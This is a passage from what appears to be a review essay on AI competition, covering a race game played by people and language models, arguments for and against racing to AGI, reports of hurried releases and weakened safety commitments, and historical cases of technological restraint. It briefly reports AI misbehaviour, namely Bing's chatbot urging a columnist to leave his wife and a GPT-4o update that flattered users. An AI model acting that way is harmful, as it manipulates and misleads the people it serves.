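Real players were less consistent. After the first round, they chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 per cent. A caption in the paper reverses this comparison, but the averages and regressions both support the direction given here. The difference is fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but they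 were not. Players' appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice of gambles, did not predict unsafe play either.

The researchers then looked for patterns they had not predicted, and the clearest was imitation. Among players who had just made a safe choice, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. Part of this difference may come from pairs that were reckless throughout. When another analysis gave each pair its own baseline, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

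The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safely, each extra step a player was ahead reduced their odds of making an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was only just statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Players who had just made an unsafe choice showed no such caution when they were ahead.

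The experiment also cannot show how much competition increased unsafe play, because every participant had a rival and a prize to win. A comparison group playing alone would have helped. And the setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm everyone.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the race with language models as players. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, so its unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of rivals.

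The models' play also depended heavily on the prompt. Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points when the prompt gave a company's executive the greatest appetite for risk rather than the least. Pham and colleagues separately tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on its understanding of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. Language models are therefore poor substitutes for human players in this game, and their play is weak evidence of how AI companies behave.

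### Assumptions behind the models

The formal models give different answers mainly because they make different assumptions about the size of the danger, the value of winning, whether one developer's restraint reduces the danger, and how soon rivals would notice cheating. None of them measures these things. Fudenberg and Koh calculate the cutoffs but do not estimate which side of them today's companies are on. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario and adjusted the strength of the commercial contest until the model's laboratories raced at that speed, so the model does not show that real laboratories would.

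Researchers have measured how volunteers and language models play one small game. The results modestly support the idea that people respond to what their rivals do, but they do not show which game the laboratories are playing.

Some of the assumptions make restraint look harder than it may be. Fudenberg and Koh's firms care only about profit, and would find it easier to hold back if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. Another assumption could make restraint look more useful than it is. The safety threshold in their model rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, but some safety research needs the latest models, so a slowdown might delay it too. People who favour racing often make this point.

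### Whether to race to artificial general intelligence

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing before they reject it. It applies mainly to governments and rests on four premises:

- developers can build AGI soon;
- whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else;
- a country's security therefore depends on who gets there first;
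- at least one rival is racing already or soon will be.

They quote the investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". That year, a US congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

Supporters of racing add three arguments. AGI could cure diseases and make people much richer, and delay could postpone those benefits. Researchers learn most about making AI safe by studying the most capable systems, and may soon use those systems to do the research. And once AI speeds up its own development, a small lead could quickly become a large one.

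Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the four premises at first and argue that racing would still be a mistake. Developers in a hurry take less care, and the dangers go beyond misaligned AI. The winner might misuse its power, or people might gradually hand control to AI systems because competition rewards it. A country that expects to lose might attack before its rival finishes. AI that can locate submarines and missiles might also make a nuclear power fear that it could not retaliate after a first strike. Technical alignment research cannot settle these problems because they require laws, treaties and new institutions, which take time.

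They reply that much safety research exists to tell developers when to stop. A test that reveals a dangerous ability is of little use if competition keeps the company from acting on the result. Racing also leaves less time to study each generation of AI. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each system before a stronger one replaces it. This argument is convincing if researchers work at a constant speed, but less so if AI does most of the safety research, because each new system might then do in weeks what its predecessor did in a year. Even then, developers would have to choose to use those systems for safety rather than for building the next model.

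The two authors then question the premise about decisive advantage. A country might need to be far ahead to dominate its rivals, and a long lead is hard to keep. Spies can steal a model's weights, competitors can train their own systems on its answers, and a desperate government could sabotage or bomb a data centre. AI that rapidly improved itself might produce a long lead, but would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the result.

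These arguments change the payoffs in steps. The dangers of a mutual race lower its value from 2 to 1, and doubts about decisive advantage lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. After these two changes, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the other side races. The game becomes a stag hunt only when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because of the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. The result depends on international cooperation being feasible and quite valuable, and they leave open how likely that is. Their numbers illustrate their judgment and are not estimates.

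They do not say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will, but they think such certainty is unrealistic. They cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investment showed it was racing to AGI. They add that talent was still moving between countries and that many leading models were open. This evidence could go out of date quickly, and a government can hide a project. But the evidence matters a great deal in a stag hunt, where racing makes sense mainly for a country that expects its rival to race, so a government that announces a race gives its rival a reason to join.

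## Whether competition leads to rushed or poor releases

Evidence about real AI companies is harder to interpret than the results of a game, because nobody can observe the same release both with and without rivals. Signs of competitive pressure would include a company giving its testers less time than it used to, moving a launch to beat or answer a rival, making its safeguards depend on what rivals do, or releasing a model with a defect that more testing would probably have caught. Short tests and hurried launches are evidence of haste, while a defect is evidence of poor quality, which can also occur when a company tests for months but looks for the wrong thing.

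### Bing, Bard and GPT-4o

Google announced a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but did not release it to the general public. Less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, anyone in Britain or America could sign up for Google's Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA. This is one of the closest things the industry has to a before-and-after comparison. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that employees who tried Bard before the launch found it untrustworthy, and that one asked colleagues not to release it. It also reported that a manager overruled her staff's view that Bard was not ready. The manager replied that she had told senior colleagues about the risks, and that they had approved a limited launch labelled as an experiment.

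When Google announced Bard in February, its advertisement showed Bard crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Google could easily have checked this. Its parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

Microsoft unveiled a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day after Google announced Bard. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". In long conversations the Bing chatbot could turn hostile or lovesick. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns. The company had some warning before the launch, because users of a trial version in India had complained of rude replies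 the previous November. OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4, the model underneath Bing's chatbot, before releasing it under its own name in March, and that version caused no comparable scandal. The two companies tuned the model differently, so the extra testing time may not fully explain the difference.

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported employees' complaints that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into a week and planned the launch party before it had the results. The company conceded that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch ahead of Google, that testers had nine days, and that an analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed. Jan Leike,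 who had led OpenAI's alignment research, left the week of the launch and complained that safety had given way to shiny products, according to Windows Central.

If both newspapers are right, OpenAI shortened the tests, based its release date on a rival's schedule, and missed a problem for lack of time. But the problem was small. In the assessment it published that August, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness as borderline "medium" risk, and its rules permitted release at that level.

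### Shorter tests and a flattering model

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety testing. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) describes a change from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testing lasted six months for GPT-4 and sometimes less than a week for newer models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) links the cuts to OpenAI's effort to keep its competitive edge.

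Another explanation is possible. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days later, said the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. GPT-4 was also the first model of its power, while many 2025 releases were modest changes to systems OpenAI had already examined and may have needed less testing. The testers were not reassured, however, and competition gave OpenAI one reason to release so often.

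An update to GPT-4o two weeks after the newspaper's report showed that modest changes can go wrong too. OpenAI began sending it to users on 24 April and started to withdraw it four days later. The update flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this and other changes weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI sided with the users. It had no specific test for sycophancy before release, although its researchers were studying related problems.

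OpenAI does not mention a rival in this account. Running the same tests for longer would probably not have helped, because they measured the wrong thing. But a company that competes for daily users has a reason to train its model on what those users like and to trust their approval. If that influenced OpenAI, competition made the model worse, even if it did not rush the release.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

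The updated Preparedness Framework also allowed OpenAI to "adjust" its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this clause.

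The conditions would make it awkward for OpenAI to lower its standards quietly, but they still leave the decision to OpenAI. If several companies adopted such a clause, one careless release could loosen the rules at all of them. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected competition to strain its standards, but it does not show that OpenAI ever lowered them. A later report is also inconclusive. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work in July, while OpenAI insists that the team remains.

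Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the model card, the document that describes a model's safety tests, about three weeks later. Google told the news site TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental and had already tested the model internally. The delay doesn't prove that Google tested the model late, but it kept outsiders from checking the tests while the first users tried the product. Google's head of product for Gemini also told TechCrunch that the company was launching models faster to keep up with the industry, but Google did not acknowledge that competition had delayed the model card.

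Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case of a company changing a safety promise because of its rivals. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause.

Anthropic loosened parts of this policy early on, for reasons that had little to do with competitors. The change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in October 2024 Anthropic extended one deadline for reassessing a model from three months to six, because frequent tests had left teams less time for thorough ones. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level in advance. In May 2025 it decided that its next set of security measures need not protect against model theft by sophisticated insiders.

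In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do, and no longer promised to follow the industry-wide standard if others did not. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

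Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons. Its tests could no longer show that a model was clearly below a danger level, but they could not show that it was above one either, so it had a weak case when it asked others to act. It also thought that a single company could not put some of the strictest safeguards in place on its own, and cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that the highest standard of protection against theft was "currently not possible".

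Anthropic replaced the old promise with three that depend on its competitors. The first two apply to models that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay until it does |
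| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers a close race against a careless rival, where the pressure to cut corners should be greatest. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it does not promise to. By its own account, no developer had yet paused alone while the others continued. Its policy change was therefore an example of race dynamics, because it was based on what Anthropic expected its rivals to do.

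Commentators disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. An Anthropic insider points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had already reserved the right, in earlier versions, to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A critic in its LessWrong discussion replies that the original read as an unconditional promise, and that Anthropic employees had not described it in conversation as depending on other companies' policies. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the company abandoned many promises, including the one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. The insider's reading is a safer basis for predicting what companies will do, because they can revise voluntary promises.

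### What independent raters found

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, publishes the best-known ratings of company safety practice. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. No company scored above a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the leading scores, out of 4, as 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a C- on preparation for existential risks, a slight improvement on the previous edition, in which every company received a D or an F in that area (Fortune, 2025).

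The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. One panellist, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said companies were now planning to release systems even if doing so was demonstrably unsafe. His claim goes further than the policies, which weaken the commitments to hold a model back but do not include a plan to release dangerous ones.

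The ratings fit the idea that companies that are behind take less care, since the three leading laboratories score best and all the failing grades went to companies further back. But leading companies can also afford larger safety teams, and a panel that relies heavily on published documents will reward those that publish more. eWeek adds that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs. OpenAI reportedly cut its testing time in 2025, but the full *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks it first for risk assessment because it runs a broader set of tests than its rivals and works with more outside testers.

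Some of the panel's advice concerns haste. The panel told OpenAI to assess the risks of using a new model inside the company before staff use it widely, "rather than after". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests and close monitoring among its safeguards for internal use. The Hugging Face break-in happened in the meantime, so the panel's advice may not have led to these safeguards.

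### Competition and quality in structural biology

Economists have measured how competition affects quality much better in science than anyone has in AI. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Each deposit comes with dates and objective scores, some of which measure how well the proposed shape fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein could therefore measure how carefully the work was done separately from how important it was.

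In a simple model, a scientist studying a protein gets a better result by letting the project mature, but waiting raises the risk that another team will publish first. Important proteins attract more teams, so the model predicts that scientists will do their hastiest and poorest work on the most important ones.

To estimate importance, Hill and Stein used only what researchers could know before they started, such as the type of protein and the number of papers already written about it. From this they predicted how often others would cite each structure. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th, in a sample of about 16,000:

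- About 6 per cent of the less important structures were in a race with another team. For the important ones the figure was 3.8 percentage points higher.
- Scientists finished the important structures about two and a half months sooner, an 11 per cent cut in a typical 1.8 years.
- The important structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality.

Hill and Stein tested whether the quality gap arises because important proteins are harder to work on. Allowing for the size of each protein shrank the gap by only about a tenth. Among projects led by the same scientist, the gap was still about half a standard deviation, though the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant. Structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to deposit a wide variety of structures, have less reason to fear a rival because they publish only about 20 per cent of their structures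 in journals, against more than 80 per cent for other scientists. The quality of their structures fell less as importance rose.

Hill and Stein then ran an experiment within a survey of researchers in several sciences, randomly varying how much competition each was told to expect. Those told to expect a lot said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Together with the comparison between groups, this makes a good case that competition causes some of the loss in quality.

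Most of that loss was temporary, because other teams later produced better versions of the same structures. But each new version usually required a new experiment, costing about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971 improving structures that others had rushed.

Like scientists, AI developers work partly in secret and gain by arriving first, and their prize is probably far larger. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, so scientists rush even though they lose fairly little by coming second. But a developer can often repair a chatbot in days, and customers who notice a defect can leave. Hill and Stein also measured accuracy, not danger. Their study is a good reason to expect competition to lower the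 quality of AI releases somewhat, but it doesn't show by how much.

The structural genomics groups are also relevant to policy because they show that scientists can work on important problems with less rushing if their funders do not reward them for being first. Clancy likewise concludes from the study that the damage depends on researchers' incentives.

### Models that companies held back

Companies have also held back finished models. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over nine months of 2019, citing the risk of misuse, at a time when it had few rivals. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it, partly to avoid speeding up the AI race. As a result, ChatGPT reached the public first. When Anthropic began to offer Claude in 2023, it explained that the gap between its model and the best public ones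 had narrowed. Its rivals had sped up anyway, so it saw less reason to wait.

A more recent delay came during intense competition. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests. It had also limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. News reports disagree about whether a further six-week delay applied to release or training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay in release, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describe a delay in training the next model.

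Investors did not punish Anthropic for waiting. Its shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, and Nolan notes that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption were going round at the time.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its use of computing power. OpenAI could have used that computing to develop its next model or serve customers, which suggests that it does not care only about speed.

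Earlier in 2026, US officials had delayed releases. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided it had similar capabilities. The government acted with few published rules. These delays show that a company can hold back a finished model and survive, since Anthropic's revenue still grew strongly that summer. They aren't evidence of voluntary caution, because the government required them.

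Customers can give AI companies a reason to take care. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares for bereaved relatives. A business that is liable for its chatbot's mistakes has reason to pay more for one that makes fewer. Anthropic has done well by selling to businesses, although it is hard to say how much of its success comes from its models' reliability and how much from other strengths, such as their skill at writing code.

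This pressure from customers corrects only defects that they can see and are harmed by. An airline soon notices if its chatbot invents refunds. It cannot easily tell whether the underlying model could help somebody make a biological weapon, and most of the harm would fall on others if it did. Pressure from paying customers is therefore likely to improve a model's everyday reliability more than its protection against catastrophe.

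### The race to the top

Amodei argues that competition can raise safety standards as well as lower them, and he founded Anthropic partly on that idea. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes how this race to the top should work. A company publishes its safety techniques so that others can use them. Its responsible practices attract talented people, and competitors adopt the same practices to avoid losing recruits. Amodei says he asks people who joined because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few have done this, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

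Amodei accepts that commercial pressure also drives a race to the bottom. He sees another problem with his own strategy, because a company has the most influence when it leads, but staying in the lead speeds up everyone else. His evidence about recruits is first-hand, but he has a strong interest in the conclusion and names no practice that spread this way.

Other companies have copied some of Anthropic's practices. In its February review of its policy, Anthropic noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. The British government had also asked companies to publish such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, so competition for staff was not the only influence.

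A more recent test involves embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working within a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them access like an employee's, without waiting for anyone else. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar pilot with four organisations. A close rival had quickly imitated Anthropic, though here too a government may have helped, because the White House had endorsed similar steps in the meantime.

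Companies have instead weakened their promises to stop. After OpenAI wrote its clause about rivals into its framework, Anthropic made its own promises depend on competitors, and by the middle of 2026 the index's panel thought Google DeepMind and Meta had retreated too. A framework or a team of evaluators requires a company to spend some money and give up some privacy, but a pause in a close race may lose it its position, and attracting admiring recruits would not make up for that. Anthropic's third promise reflects this difference, since it commits the company to copy a rival's better safeguard at similar cost but not necessarily to delay a release for it.

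Companies sometimes do costly safety work without a binding promise. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes the company's February goal of finding weaknesses in its filters against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bounty programme. Anthropic reported meeting the goal in October, almost three months early, although it both set the goal and judged the result.

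The companies' lobbying is harder to reconcile with a race to the top. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the New York legislator Alex Bores points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. Fear of falling behind is a poor excuse for this, because an audit law would bind a company's American competitors too. A company that wanted to be careful but feared falling behind if it acted alone should welcome such a law.

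### Haste and quality

The evidence that competition hurries releases is fairly strong. It includes leaks and public statements from several companies, and Google's change of course after ChatGPT is hard to explain any other way. Companies seldom publish how long they test, so how much testing time a typical release loses is unknown. The delays of 2026 show that companies in a close race do not always rush, at least when they have money in reserve or a government steps in.

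There is less evidence about quality. AI models have become much more capable during years of fierce competition, so any loss of quality is relative to what the same companies could have released with more time. Bard's false claim about the telescope looks like carelessness, but the flattering version of GPT-4o had more to do with what OpenAI chose to measure. Hill and Stein's results make some loss of quality likely, but nobody has compared the defects of hurried AI releases with those of unhurried ones. Embedded evaluators could make that comparison possible by recording how long a company tested each model and what went wrong with it afterwards.

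## Whether societies have held back profitable technologies before

Technological restraint means delaying, limiting or giving up a technology that offers real gains to those who would use it. Abandoning an invention that did not work or lost money does not count. Most of the difficulty in studying restraint is telling the two apart.

Maas, who questioned the convergence argument, has also been collecting candidate cases. He put the list at about 160 and said many needed much more investigation. His essay *Paths Untaken* (2022), on the legal site Verfassungsblog, describes about twenty. They include a ban on firearms that Japan's Tokugawa shoguns maintained for 250 years, a Soviet forerunner of the internet that a committee cancelled, and Edward Teller's unbuilt bomb, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

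*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by the research group AI Impacts, uses a stricter test. It counts a case as a resisted temptation only if someone had a strong incentive to go ahead and held back because of harms that would not soon affect them, such as risks to distant people. The group has studied three cases closely and lists others it has not investigated, including genetically modified crops and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.

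Several of Maas's candidates would probably fail that test. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed the mills, so the delay did not come from a decision to hold back. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to the masculine image of petrol cars, but the electric cars' batteries also gave them a short range, so buyers may simply have preferred the more useful car.

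Maas points out that when a government gives up a weapon because of its risks or a treaty, later observers may assume that the weapon would never have worked. Unbuilt technologies also leave few records, so he thinks his list of technologies that were held back is too short. But the list omits technologies that people tried and failed to stop, so it cannot show how often restraint succeeds.

### Geoengineering

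The largest sums in the three studies concern a plan to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring the world benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

No single country or company could collect most of that. A large country might gain about $10 billion a year on balance. A coastal city could protect itself by building dykes for the same money or less. An oil company might hope to keep selling oil, but it would risk a backlash in its main markets.

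Most climate scientists opposed solar geoengineering, and for decades only one or two papers on it appeared each year. After Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, broke the taboo in 2006, the number rose to more than 50 a year by 2009. Environmental groups, sometimes working with indigenous groups, helped stop both of the outdoor experiments that AI Impacts counts as attempted between 2010 and 2023.

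Governments say they cannot go ahead without knowing the risks, and opponents have blocked the experiments that would measure them. That makes it hard to say how much anyone has given up by holding back. The technology may also be harder to use than the cost estimates imply. Hack, McNeill and colleagues (2025) argue in *Engineering and logistical concerns add practical limitations to stratospheric aerosol injection strategies* that practical obstacles limit what such schemes could do.

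The scientists' norm does not bind outsiders. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* reports that the start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons of sulphur dioxide over Baja California in April 2022. American legislators have since tried to replace the norm with law. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) notes that many state legislatures introduced bills between 2024 and 2026 to ban or strictly regulate outdoor research and use.

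### Nuclear power

France and the United States have treated nuclear power very differently. After the 1973 oil crisis, France announced a huge building programme without a public or parliamentary debate, and eventually got about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors. In the United States, local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s, and their movement spread. It never won a national ban, but federal regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. According to AI Impacts, reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. The group cannot tell whether campaigners intended this or whether the regulator had no reason to want plants built.

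To estimate what the United States gave up, AI Impacts supposes that a fifth of the country's electricity came from cheaply built nuclear reactors. Replacing coal with them would save Americans $16 billion a year and, through cleaner air, prevent about 20,000 early deaths. Replacing natural gas would save close to nothing and prevent about 2,000 early deaths. The gas figures are the better guide to recent years, because coal's share of American electricity fell from 45 to 20 per cent between 2010 and 2022, while the share of gas rose. The estimate assumes much lower building costs, such as South Korea's, which are about a quarter of American ones.

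Utilities and their customers could have shared the financial saving. But a reactor's owner earns nothing from the deaths the reactor prevents, so the companies had less reason to fight for nuclear power than its total value suggests.

Germany is a clearer case of restraint, because its reactors already existed and worked. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, there were large protests, and Angela Merkel's government decided to close every nuclear plant. One economic study, cited by AI Impacts, found that closing half of them each year added $1.6 billion in operating costs, did $1.8 billion in climate damage and caused 1,100 more deaths from air pollution. The country saved about $0.2 billion a year in waste and accident risk.

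Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new reactors, calling the abandonment of nuclear power a mistake that had cost more than €50 billion. In 2011, after Fukushima, 94 per cent of voters rejected the new reactors.

### Human challenge trials

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers vaccinate thousands of people and wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately infect a small number of vaccinated volunteers, so they can learn sooner whether the vaccine works. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part. But the first COVID-19 challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

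AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months, saving the United States $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and, depending on the method of calculation, 20,000 to 110,000 lives. Another study, described in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials*, estimated a gain of one to eight months.

These estimates may be too high. AI Impacts assumes that researchers could have been ready by July 2020, but it also says that preparation takes at least eight months. Counting from January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, eight months of preparation and a two-month trial would have lasted until November, when Pfizer reported the results of its ordinary trial. In *Vaccine Challenge Trials Present Ethical Issues to IRBs, HRPPs*, the ethicist Alex John London adds that researchers would still have had to check that the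 vaccines were safe for older people, which the ordinary trials did while testing whether the vaccines worked.

The obstacle was the system of review boards that must approve research on people. Congress created it in 1974 after a series of scandals, including the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left black men's syphilis untreated. A board can expect public disgrace if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but it rarely hears again about a useful trial it blocked. American boards do not have to justify their decisions, and researchers cannot appeal.

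Researchers disagree about how much the drug companies lost in this case. AI Impacts' case study says Pfizer or Moderna could probably have made billions more by launching two months earlier. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, is less sure, because demand for vaccines was not changing quickly and a company could have sold the same doses later.

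Review boards slowed the use of challenge trials but did not end it. Researchers ran at least 60 of these trials between 1970 and 2018, for diseases such as malaria, cholera and influenza.

### Human cloning and encryption

Barnett and colleagues accept human cloning as a counterexample to their theory. Scottish researchers cloned a sheep in 1996 and Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has shown that a cloned child exists, and many countries ban attempts to create one. Three facts weaken the counterexample: cloning animals often fails, a clinic could not improve its technique without endangering children, and most infertile couples have other treatments. Barnett and colleagues also observe that cloning has been feasible for only about one human generation, which is too short a time to show that people have given it up for good.

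They say that American restrictions on encryption, their counterexample, collapsed within five years in the 1990s. But Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, conclude that export controls kept encryption from spreading widely for forty years before the controls failed.

The United States classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a separate licence for each foreign sale and had to name the final customer. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Selling a second, more secure version at home was expensive, and foreign buyers would have realised that theirs was inferior. Companies therefore often sold weak encryption to everyone, so the export rule weakened security inside the United States too. Under a deal in 1992, the government readily approved products whose keys were no longer than 40 bits,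 which an ordinary personal computer could break in about a month.

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but give officials a copy of every key. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how companies, privacy groups and politicians from both parties opposed it. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the chip. The government then tried to have private firms hold the keys, but failed again. In September 1999 it gave up nearly all its controls on retail encryption products.

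Several pressures defeated the policy. Online commerce needed encryption, and foreign companies sold it. One forecast put American losses from the export rules at $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. Programmers around the world shared the code freely, and American courts began to consider whether publishing it was protected speech. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the industry's warnings about lost growth abroad ended the plan to hold copies of keys.

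Forty years overstates the controls' success, because for much of that time hardly anyone outside governments wanted encryption. Civilian interest grew quickly in the late 1970s, after researchers published a way for strangers to exchange secret messages. Counting from then, the controls still delayed a useful technology for about two decades.

American officials used similar powers on AI when they ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department lifted the suspension on 30 June 2026 after a security review, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The order could take effect immediately because the models ran on computers Anthropic controlled. Officials could not have suspended a model with published weights this way, just as they could not contain encryption code in the 1990s.

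### Conditions for restraint, compared with generative AI

Six conditions recur in these cases, though not every case has all six. Some made restraint less of a sacrifice or easier to enforce. Others gave people a motive to hold back, or made a delay last longer than anyone planned.

Lost learning is the least obvious. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut the cost of building more by a roughly constant fraction. When construction slowed, builders stopped learning how to make reactors cheaper and safer, and the high price became another reason not to build them. Korzekwa sees something similar in geoengineering, where a lack of experiments leaves people without evidence that might reassure them.

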